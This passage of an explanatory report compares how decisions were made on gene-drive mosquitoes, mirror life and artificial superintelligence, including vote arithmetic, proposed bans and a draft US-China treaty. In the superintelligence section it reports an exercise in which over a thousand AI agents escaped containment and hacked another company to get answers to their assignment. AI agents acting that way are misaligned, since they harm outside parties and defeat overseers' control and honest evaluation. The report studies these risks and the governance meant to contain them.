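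Truthdig and Beyond GM's *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025) both put the margin at one vote, but neither gives the count in each chamber. A result can be close in one chamber even when there is a large majority overall. For example, if non-governmental members had backed a motion by 600 to 200 and governments had opposed it by 101 to 100, it would have failed despite having 700 of the 1,001 votes in favour.

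The default also mattered, because the proposed moratorium would have lasted until IUCN's congress "formally votes to decide otherwise" (IUCN). If it had already been in force, such closely divided members might not have reached the majority needed to lift it.

The Wildlife Conservation Society had argued that a moratorium could block research that might save people from malaria (WCS 2025). More than 90 organisations had called for a moratorium, and GMWatch's *No “undo button” for nature* (2025) includes the complaint that "our communities are not test subjects". Scientists were also divided. Beyond GM, which opposed the policy, describes rival open letters with more than 100 signatures each.

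The voters represented governments and organisations with an interest in conservation. Of the 19 British members that voted on the policy, 17 supported it, including several zoos, wildlife charities and the environment ministry. The voters were well placed to judge the danger to wildlife, but they had no special authority to decide how many prevented malaria deaths would justify that danger.

### Burkina Faso stops the trials

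Target Malaria, a research consortium funded largely by the Gates Foundation, had worked in Burkina Faso since 2012. In August 2025 it released 16,000 genetically modified mosquitoes, and the authorities shut the project down a week later, Grist reports. The modification made most of the mosquitoes' offspring male. It was not a gene drive and would have disappeared from the wild population within a few generations. The researchers wanted to learn how such mosquitoes survive and move before anyone considered releasing a gene drive.

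The government announced that it would end all of the project's work and destroy its mosquitoes, but gave no detailed scientific reason. A coalition of local civil society groups had campaigned against the project, calling the technology unpredictable and ethically troubling and urging the country to use safer methods. The military government, which took power in 2022, was also tightening its control over foreign-funded organisations. Target Malaria said it had followed the country's laws and had approval from regulators and the agreement of the village where it released the mosquitoes.

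If both accounts are accurate, the trial needed the village's consent, but that consent didn't prevent the national government from halting it. Critics of the project could reasonably object at this early stage, because a drive would be harder to stop once it was ready. But halting a trial of mosquitoes that couldn't spread for long meant losing evidence about whether a drive would be safe. The government that made the decision was unelected, so its decision is weak evidence of what most people in Burkina Faso wanted.

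### What 196 vetoes do to a good proposal

The Convention on Biological Diversity has 196 parties. Suppose they all had to approve a gene drive that would do more good than harm, and each had an independent 99% chance of judging it correctly. The chance that all would approve it is 0.99¹⁹⁶, or about 14%. For that chance to reach 90%, each party could be wrong no more than about once in 1,860 decisions.

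Ignoring just a few objections makes a large difference.

| Objections allowed | Chance that the good proposal passes |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| 1 | 42% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 5 | 99% |

Real negotiations do better than the first row suggests, partly because the parties talk to one another. If negotiators won over nine in ten of the parties that wrongly objected, the chance of agreement would rise from 14% to 82%. Under a consensus rule, a party with doubts can stay silent. If half of the remaining objectors did so, the chance would rise to 91%. Governments often negotiate in regional groups, which reduces the number of separate judgements. Ten groups that each had a 99% chance of being right would all agree about 90% of the time.

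However, bargaining has drawbacks. Negotiators often win over an objector by weakening the text, which is probably why the 2018 decision contains phrases such as "where appropriate". Governments can also hold out for concessions, as Buchanan and Tullock feared.

The 14% counts against gene drives only if a release needs consensus. At present, a country can approve a release without the other parties' agreement, whereas a worldwide ban needs consensus. A ban that would do more good than harm would therefore face the same odds as the drive in the example. If every release needed worldwide consensus, vetoes would block nearly all bad drives as well as most good ones. Even if each of the 196 parties had a 90% chance of wrongly approving a harmful drive, the chance that all of them would do so is about one in a billion, provided their mistakes were independent.

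### People with malaria, neighbouring states and the world

People who live with malaria can argue that they have the most at stake. Malaria mostly kills young African children, and their families would live among the modified mosquitoes if anything went wrong. That makes them unusually well placed to weigh the danger against the benefit. A distant voter loses nothing by wrongly blocking a drive. Speak Up Africa, a health advocacy group, made the case for these communities after the IUCN vote in *IUCN Abu Dhabi Congress Sets New Course* (Ghanaian Times, 2025).

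How local communities should give their consent is a much harder question. Unlike a patient offered an experimental drug, a villager can't opt out of a mosquito that her neighbours have accepted. Indigenous organisations told Grist that free, prior and informed consent must come before any use on their territories. That is practical for a trial in one village. But if a drive would spread through 1,000 villages and each had a veto, a good proposal would be approved only about once in 23,000 attempts, even if each village independently judged it correctly 99% of the time. Requiring only the first village's consent would let it decide for the other 999.

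Neighbouring states can object that the mosquitoes will reach them whether they agree or not. Their people would face much the same risks as people in the country that approved the release, but couldn't vote there. The Cartagena Protocol, a biosafety agreement with 173 parties, requires governments to notify and consult countries that a modified organism might reach and seriously harm, but it doesn't give those countries a veto.

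Such a veto would block far fewer good proposals than a worldwide one. Burkina Faso has six neighbours, and if each judged a good proposal correctly 99% of the time, all six would approve it 94% of the time. But a drive would also spread beyond those neighbours. If it could reach 40 countries and all of them had a veto, the figure would fall to 67%, which is a reason to use a supermajority rule across the region instead.

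The rest of the world has a claim to a say because extinction is permanent and a species doesn't belong only to the countries where it lives. *Support for motion 133 by the Working group Ethics in Action* (2025), from an ethics group of the IUCN French Committee, cites responsibility to future generations, who can't vote, as one reason to support the moratorium. The first release would also set a precedent for drives in other species, some of which could do more damage abroad. The brushtail possum is a destructive pest in New Zealand but a protected native animal in Australia, so a drive meant to eliminate it in New Zealand could be a disaster if it spread to Australia.

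For a mosquito that lives only in Africa, this global claim seems to support common safety standards more than a worldwide veto. Most of the world would face little of the ecological risk, and would suffer none of the malaria deaths if a drive were mistakenly refused. African states could decide together whether to permit a drive that met those standards, and local communities could decide whether to host the trials. The case for a wider vote is much stronger for an animal found on several continents.

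The design of a drive could also change who needs to agree. Some researchers are developing drives that lose the ability to copy themselves after a limited number of generations. If these worked reliably, a country could try one in a small area without making the decision for its neighbours. But it would have to release more mosquitoes, and repeat the releases, to protect as many people as it could with a drive that keeps copying itself.

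## Mirror life: restraint by scientists before the technology exists

Mirror life is a hypothetical kind of organism built from mirror-image molecules. It has no use as compelling as fighting malaria with gene drives. In December 2024, a group of scientists, some of whom had hoped to create mirror life, called for a halt to such work before anyone could succeed.

### What a mirror organism would be

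Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right gloves. Organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA with right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would consist entirely of the opposite forms. None exists, and none could evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and all the molecules would have to reverse at once.

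Many defences against bacteria depend on molecules that fit together by shape. "My left glove won't fit my right hand," the biologist Katarzyna Adamala explained in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. The receptors that immune cells use to detect invaders also have a handedness, so they might miss a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria might also be unable to attack it.

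Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) feared in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that mirror bacteria could spread through many ecosystems like an invasive species and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Doctors might develop new drugs and farmers might grow resistant crops, but these measures could not protect the world's forests and wild animals.

### Scientists who changed their minds

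In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund. Ornes (2026) reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that mirror bacteria were a favourite. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," recalled John Glass, who works on artificial cells. That year the foundation awarded $3 million for a project to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Adamala and the biochemist Michael Kay were among those who hoped to help create them.

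Chemists at Purdue University had pointed out the danger in 1992, but hardly anyone followed it up. Glass does not remember any immunologists at the 2019 meeting. Kevin Esvelt, a pioneer of CRISPR gene drives who had also warned about their dangers, began looking into mirror life around that time with money from the charity Open Philanthropy. In 2022 he told David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, about his concerns, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman hoped so too, and asked ecologists and immunologists. Eventually a larger group, including Adamala, tried and failed to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity.

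Thirty-eight scientists signed the resulting article in *Science*, which came with a 299-page technical report. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that the signatories included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. It is hard to suspect Adamala, Kay and Glass of self-interest, because they argued against work they had wanted to do, whereas the physicists who reviewed the Brookhaven and CERN colliders had approved machines that their colleagues wanted to run. Many other signatories, such as the immunologists, had less to give up.

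The signatories were surer about some steps in the argument than about the outcome. Jack Szostak, one of the Nobel laureates, was "absolutely 100 percent sure" that mirror bacteria would resist the viruses that infect ordinary ones, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025). But in their joint article, the signatories wrote only that they "cannot rule out" a worldwide disaster. They called their analysis "necessarily uncertain" and gave no probability. Kay said in a statement quoted by IFLScience that there wasn't enough information for a definitive estimate of the risk.

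### What they wanted to stop, and what that would cost

Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create a mirror organism unless compelling evidence emerged that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The recommendation covered organisms designed to die outside the laboratory, because accidents could happen and somebody could later make a version without the safeguards. They asked funders to refuse such work, and wanted to prevent anyone from producing a complete set of mirror genes or proteins. They proposed no new limits on research into individual mirror molecules, and wanted most research on ordinary artificial cells to continue.

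Mirror molecules could make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly and often reacts to them only mildly. Mirror bacteria might produce these molecules, or perhaps serve as living treatments. But WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) concludes that these benefits don't require the bacteria, since better chemical methods could supply enough of the molecules. Forgoing mirror bacteria therefore means paying more to make the same drugs and losing some scientific knowledge.

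The earlier break-even formula shows why that matters. If, to use invented figures, a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm and the bacteria would add only 0.1 units of benefit, the highest acceptable risk is about 0.1%. People who disagree about whether the risk is 1% or 50% should therefore still agree on a ban.

### Promises and enforceable rules

Scientists discussed the warning at several meetings in 2025, including one in Paris in June and one in Manchester in September. The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, held a workshop in Washington later that month. According to the academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), speakers largely agreed that mirror molecules could be useful, but differed widely on how dangerous a mirror cell would be. The academies endorsed no conclusion. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life*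 (2025) describes another American workshop, where more than 125 participants discussed how oversight could develop alongside the science rather than whether anyone should do the work at all.

The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a charity that people who wrote the warning helped to found, asked for the first of these workshops and supported the second. Critics did speak at the National Academies' meeting. But the number of meetings partly reflects one organisation's efforts, so it is weak evidence of how widely scientists share that organisation's concern.

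The positions in the table come from The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, Ornes, WHO and United Nations University.

| Who | Position | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories at the Spirit of Asilomar conference, February 2025 | Nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks | Their reputations |
| UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee | A precautionary worldwide moratorium | Nothing |
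| Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other charities | No money for research leading to a mirror microbe | Control over their own grants |
| UK Research and Innovation, a public funder | Mirror biology is a topic with a potential for misuse | Guidance to researchers, with no ban |
| WHO, February 2026 | Mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm and offers few benefits | Guidance to governments |
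| UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, March 2026 | International safeguards should come well before the capability | Advice only |

Only the charities' refusals have direct force, and another funder could pay for what they turn down. The Biological Weapons Convention is binding and forbids member states to develop germs as weapons, but it allows peaceful research and has no inspectors. BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) reports that people are considering a ban under that convention and legal limits on the mirror DNA that companies may make and sell.

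Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity have urged precaution with synthetic life in general since 2012. In August 2026, delegates preparing the parties' next decision still disagreed over whether it should "urge" governments to be cautious about synthetic biology or only "remind" them to be. A 2025 presentation published by the National Academies described current governance as "not equipped" to prevent, detect or respond to mirror life.

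### The sceptics

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, doubts that mirror bacteria would escape the immune system. He told BBC Science Focus that short chains of mirror amino acids had provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also said that several common antibiotics don't depend on handedness, and that chemists could make mirror versions of others. Other critics point out that some sugar chains on ordinary microbes come in both forms, and that the immune system recognises both.

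These are good reasons to doubt the worst predictions, but they don't refute them. Adamala and colleagues had claimed that mirror proteins don't *reliably* trigger antibodies, which is compatible with strong responses in some studies. Timothy Hand, an immunologist who signed the warning, wasn't worried at first because the body can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind when he considered that earlier steps in detecting an infection might fail. Even if Perrin is right about antibiotics, they would do little for wild plants and animals.

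Others think the organism is too remote to worry about. The biotechnologist Andy Ellington told Ornes that among threats to humanity it ranked "about position 382 on my list", though he favoured more research. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist, pointed out in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) that nobody knows whether mirror organisms could survive outside tightly controlled conditions. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, thinks that mirror organisms are far beyond present science and that a broad moratorium on early research would be premature. Remoteness is a better argument against restricting early research, which could lead to drugs soon, than against banning the organism itself, since that ban would stop nothing anyone can do today.

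Waiting is also valuable because scientists can learn more about the risks and possible defenses without creating the organism. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, offers grants for studies of how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and which antibiotics would work. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports that scientists may now have a way to detect mirror life. Detection might reveal an escape or a secret project, but it wouldn't reverse a spread that had already begun.

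### Where to draw the line

The main dispute concerns mirror ribosomes. A ribosome is the part of a cell that builds proteins, and a mirror version could produce mirror proteins for medicine. Adamala would stop there, because she thinks the remaining path to a mirror organism would be fairly short. Zhu thinks the gap is very large and wants the ribosome for making drugs. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, would rather nobody made a mirror ribosome, but could accept one that was never put into a cell.

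The 2024 article drew the line at a complete set of mirror genes or proteins and didn't single out ribosomes, so some scientists now want to stop earlier than it recommended. Sebastian Oehm, who also co-wrote the article, argued that "you don't want to draw the line just before the final bad outcome", because even a small step over it would then put the world at risk. He also co-founded a company that explores mirror proteins, so he has an interest in keeping research on molecules unrestricted.

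John Evans and four colleagues proposed a softer approach in *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Scientists would agree in advance on points at which to stop and consider whether to continue. Two of the five, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, had signed the 2024 warning. A reply in the same journal, *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, objected that the proposal neglects people who would create mirror organisms to cause a catastrophe. Such people wouldn't stop to deliberate, and could use whatever careful researchers had published before stopping. Guarding against them requires stopping research earlier, which would prevent more of the useful work.

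Any limit on research also needs a precise definition. The legal scholar Alta Charo told the National Academies workshop that early bans on human cloning often covered harmless laboratory work because they defined cloning badly. A rule against "mirror biology" could likewise cover harmless drug research.

### Why agreement came more easily here

The low benefit of mirror life seems to be the best of the three possible explanations for scientists' agreement. The dispute over mirror ribosomes offers a rough test, because it involves the same scientists and technology at a similar stage, but a more useful product. Scientists agree less about the ribosomes. However, a mirror ribosome is also much less dangerous than a mirror organism, which could also explain the weaker agreement. And scientists saw great medical promise in mirror bacteria in 2019, so they came to see less benefit partly as they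 became alarmed.

Another explanation is that few laboratories could do the work. None can at present, and The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports an estimate that it would take 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars. Restraint is easier to maintain when few laboratories are capable. If five were capable and each had a 2% chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 10%. With 100 laboratories, it would be 87%. But a small number of capable actors doesn't by itself produce agreement. Perhaps only two countries could carry out solar geoengineering over everyone else's objections, and governments still can't agree on it.

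The lack of an industry probably helps too, since no company would lose a product if governments banned mirror bacteria. Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which many countries were reluctant to renounce after the United States had used them. But recombinant DNA also had few laboratories and almost no industry when biologists paused some experiments in 1974, and within a year, at Asilomar, they decided to resume most of the work, from which they expected important benefits. That comparison again suggests that low benefit is the main explanation, though a few cases can't settle the matter.

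### Who could lift the restraint

The 2024 article and the Spirit of Asilomar statement both allow for a change of mind if the evidence is good enough, but neither names anyone to decide whether it is. Charo described a similar gap in human gene editing, where the organisers of a 2015 international summit advised waiting for a "societal consensus" that they never defined. She thought this amounted to calling for a prohibition. Esvelt would accept a prohibition on mirror life, since he thinks the pause should perhaps be indefinite.

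Each funder can reverse its own refusal to fund the work, so the decision would fall to the most optimistic funder that can afford it. The scientists who signed the warning have the expertise to assess new evidence, but they have no authority over that funder and no mandate from the people at risk. WHO notes that the harm might fall disproportionately on low- and middle-income countries.

Governments could decide by treaty whether to permit mirror life. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention usually decide by consensus, so any one of them could block a ban or, once it was adopted, prevent its repeal. A veto over repeal would be much easier to defend for mirror life than for a gene drive, because so little would be lost if a member used it wrongly. A panel of scientists could judge whether the evidence met a standard that governments had set in advance, and the governments could then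 vote on whether to lift the ban.

The standard would be hard to write. Studies of single molecules might show that the danger is smaller than the signatories feared, but they can't show how a whole organism would behave in a forest or an ocean. If "compelling evidence" means a test of the organism itself, nobody could obtain it without breaking the ban. That is tolerable while mirror bacteria have no important use that chemistry can't match. If someone found such a use, governments would need a procedure for reconsidering the ban, which none of the statements so far provides.

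## Artificial superintelligence: national bills and a proposed treaty

Chemists could get most of what mirror bacteria would offer in other ways, and nobody can make the bacteria yet. Artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at almost every mental task, might bring greater benefits than any earlier technology. Several large companies are already trying to build it, and they don't need the consent of people in other countries.

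### What counts as superintelligence

A ban needs a definition that a court or an inspector can apply, and the main proposals define superintelligence differently. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a treaty drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI. The treaty defines superintelligence as any AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could test for that safely, so the treaty would presume that anyone who breaks its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

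The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the United States in September 2026 sets a lower threshold for superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the term to any AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so, and to AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes superintelligence as AI that can compromise national security by itself, escape human oversight and upend international stability.

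Under the American wording, a system that matched people at a wide range of office work could be illegal even if it posed no danger to anyone. A ban that broad would forgo more of the technology's benefits than a narrower one.

### Estimates of the danger and the benefit

Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%. They also cite Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes a Google DeepMind engineer, speaking for himself, who called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

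Other forecasters are far less worried. In the 2022 tournament that Clancy drew on, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%. Those forecasts predate most of the recent progress. The estimates are also not directly comparable, since some cover only extinction, some include lesser catastrophes, and some assume that superintelligence arrives. Even so, they range from under 1% to near certainty, and no experiment short of building a superintelligence would settle the question.

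The claimed benefits are just as uncertain. Amodei predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, and perhaps double the human lifespan. In Jones's model, longer lives justify far more risk than greater wealth does.

But a ban on superintelligence would give up only the benefits that lesser AI couldn't deliver. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a campaign group, argues that controllable tools could still drive scientific discovery and cure diseases. If he is right, a ban would give up much less than Amodei's predictions suggest. Nobody knows how much of that medical progress would require superintelligence.

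### Bostrom's case for a short delay

Refusing to permit superintelligence would also lead to deaths if it could prevent people from dying of old age. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped name the unilateralist's curse, compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom asks what timing would be best for people alive today, and deliberately leaves out later generations.

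His simplest calculation assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. A successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *p* is the chance that it kills everyone, building it lengthens the average life when

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

so any risk below about 97% is acceptable. Scher and colleagues call even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. They and Bostrom could agree completely about the risk and still reach opposite decisions.

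Building superintelligence now may be better than never building it but worse than waiting. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% today and safety research is reducing it. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, so on Bostrom's figures an average person gains from a year's delay if it cuts the risk by more than about half a percentage point. An 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying each year would need a cut of more than four points. A healthy 20-year-old loses nothing by waiting a year, even if the risk doesn't fall. A vote on timing could therefore divide the old from the young even if everyone believed the same forecast.

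Bostrom's fuller models allow for discounting and for each extra year being worth less than the one before. In many of them, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, because researchers may learn most about safety when they can study the actual system. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

The most obvious objection is that he leaves out future people. Bostrom's own *Astronomical Waste* (2003) counted everyone who might ever live, and concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Another objection is that 1,400 years is a guess. If success would only double the remaining 40 years, the acceptable risk drops from 97% to 50%. Improvements in ordinary medicine would make little difference. If they doubled the 40 years without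 superintelligence, and success still brought 1,400, the limit would be 94%. The mathematician Olle Häggström also objects to imposing such a gamble on people who haven't consented to it, an objection the next section considers.

Unlike Bostrom, Scher and colleagues want to halt before anyone trains a dangerous system, since nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. Once such a system exists, governments have to control everyone who might run it as well as everyone who might train another. Bostrom would pause briefly after a superintelligence is finished but before it is deployed, which requires it to stay safely contained while people study it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that during a safety exercise, more than a thousand of OpenAI's AI agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to find answers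 to their assignment. The containment may have failed partly because it was weaker than what a developer would use for a superintelligence, but the agents were also much weaker than a superintelligence.

### Who could certify safety and public support

In October 2025 FLI published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including prominent AI researchers. The prohibition would last at least until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and keep it under control. The statement does not specify who would decide whether either condition had been met.

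Applying the first condition requires deciding how low the risk must be to count as "safely" and what share of scientists must agree to count as "broad consensus". In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of the researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task, and the other 62% gave a lower chance. If "safely" meant a risk below 10% and "broad consensus" meant a simple majority, researchers' views arguably met the condition two years before the statement appeared. The signatories plainly wanted something stricter. But if the risk had to be below one in a million and 95% of scientists had to agree, the ban might never end.

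The UN-backed Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could assess the evidence, as could the group that produces the International AI Safety Report, which Westminster Brief describes as a scientific assessment guided by 100 experts from 30 countries. Neither group has authority over developers. Respected researchers disagree so widely that whoever chose a group's members would also influence its verdict. The companies that want permission to continue have the best evidence about the newest systems.

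Public buy-in could be required from different groups of people. If a majority in each of the UN's 193 member states had to agree, any one country's public could veto the technology. If only a majority in the developer's country had to agree, a country with about 4% of the world's people could approve an American project for everyone else. The requirement could instead be a majority of humanity, but no government or institution holds world referendums, and polls in countries without free speech might measure only what people think it is safe to say.

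Polls also leave room for interpretation. FLI's survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 found that 64% thought nobody should develop "superhuman" AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only the first group might accept a scientific panel's approval. A YouGov poll for ControlAI in January 2025 found that 60% of British adults favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI models, and that 87% would require developers to prove their systems safe before release. Large majorities want restraint, but these answers don't show how long people would wait, or whether they would still support a ban if it delayed a cure for cancer.

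### Bills in Washington and London

The national proposals differ most in what a developer may do while the evidence is still unclear.

| Proposal | Trigger | Decider | Duration | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's bill, United States | Superintelligence, or any one of six "precursor" traits | Congress sets the ban; a new Department of Artificial Intelligence approves other advanced systems | Permanent ban; pause on advanced AI until the department has rules | Not passed |
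| Alex Sobel's bill, Britain | Developing, deploying or operating superintelligence | Parliament sets the ban; the government monitors and enforces it | Open-ended | Not passed; government opposed |
| Anthropic's leaked draft, United States | An imminent catastrophic risk from a particular model | A court, at the government's request | Case by case | Draft under revision |

The precursor traits make the American bill much stricter than its name suggests. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Another trait is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill would outlaw existing AI, because its sponsors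 have said that current models can automate such research. Penalties include up to 20 years in prison and apply to reckless as well as deliberate violations.

As in the dispute over mirror ribosomes, there is a reason to draw the line early. AI that designs better AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, could move from ordinary to dangerous abilities faster than a regulator could respond. But lawmakers could ban that process without banning every system capable of deception. Casar has since said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be a priority for the next Congress and might attract Republican support. Republicans control both chambers of the current Congress, and the present bill will lapse unless it passes before that Congress ends in January 2027.

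The bill's pause on other advanced AI would be easier for a government to end than its ban on superintelligence. Only Congress could repeal the ban, but the pause would end once the new department had working rules, and a president who wanted faster development could appoint someone willing to write lenient ones. A board of experts would give the department independent advice, but the department could presumably ignore it.

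Some employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill. One, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people shouldn't play such games. Their support deserves some weight, like that of the biologists who gave up mirror life, because the ban could end their own jobs. But a few endorsements don't show what most staff think.

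Senator Josh Hawley's earlier bill would instead require the Department of Energy to test any AI whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers who failed to comply, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. A count of operations is easier to check than a list of abilities, but it is a poor measure of danger because better methods can produce the same abilities with less computing.

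ControlAI drafted the British bill. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* lists preventing the development of superintelligence within the United Kingdom as its first purpose. Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it on 8 September 2026. Three days later, more than 70 members of both houses, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a global agreement. Stan reported in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (2026) that the government didn't consider the bill the right approach. Figueiredo reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that it was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. Bills like Sobel's rarely become law without government support.

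Supporters in the House of Lords point to a British precedent, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). In 1984 a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed a 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory, when nobody could yet keep one alive that long. Many countries later adopted the limit. This shows that a country can set a boundary before science reaches it, and that others may follow. However, superintelligence has no boundary as clear as a number of days.

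Developers have also made proposals. In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to "pace" AI development. In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that, under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, with wording that Anthropic admitted was "not precise enough".

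Under that draft, uncertainty favours the developer, as it favoured CERN when opponents of the Large Hadron Collider went to court. A government that could show only a 10% chance of catastrophe at some unknown date might lose, because it couldn't show that the danger was imminent. Sanders and Casar's bill would require developers to get approval before deploying an advanced system, so uncertainty would favour refusal. In December, critics again thought an Anthropic proposal too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports safety experts' warning that Amodei's proposed legislation to slow advanced AI would still allow dangerous progress.

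### A treaty governed by two countries

Scher and colleagues think a ban can work only if it covers the whole world. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the ban elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Their draft treaty, published in November 2025, therefore begins with those two countries and aims to bring in nearly every other country.

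Training an AI means adjusting billions of numerical settings through vast numbers of arithmetic operations. The treaty would ban any training that used more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the level at which Hawley's tests would begin. Training that used between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and could use only methods from an approved list. Smaller projects would be unrestricted. The upper limit is low even by the standards of 2025, by which time training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had taken about four times as many operations. People could go on using existing models, and the treaty would make exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

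Inspectors would enforce these limits by monitoring the chips. No one could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach the level that requires approval in about a week and the banned level in two years. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the few factories able to make them.

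The treaty would also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a project at the treaty's computing limit could match one that needs 100 times as much computing today. Ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous, and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so inspectors could interview many of them.

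An Executive Council would govern the treaty by consensus, with the United States and China as its only members at first. A technical body would recommend changes, and either country could veto them. In an emergency, the head of that body could change the limits immediately, but the change would expire after 30 days unless both countries approved it. Either government could therefore keep the ban in place against the other's wishes, or stop the limits from being tightened as technology improved. The council could add members, but it would initially exclude countries with nearly four-fifths of the world's people.

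The draft leaves open the exact conditions for lifting the ban. Possible conditions include years of success in making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, agreement that the methods work, and a cautious, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. World leaders might also require progress on unemployment and concentrated power. Each added condition reduces the chance of wrongly permitting superintelligence but increases the chance of wrongly refusing it.

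Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would give up useful AI, surrender the American lead, risk exposing secrets during inspections, and hurt companies and financial markets. Authoritarian governments could also misuse its surveillance. The treaty also might not last. Leaders could one day have to choose between letting a secret project finish first and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

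The treaty mainly controls AI training because it is meant to take effect before AI can do much AI research. A year later, the assumption that it will do so looks weaker. Reason reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. If existing models can speed up the development of their successors, a ban that still lets people use those models must also control their use in AI research. Scher and colleagues anticipated this problem and warned that the necessary controls would be more invasive.

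### The United Nations in September 2026

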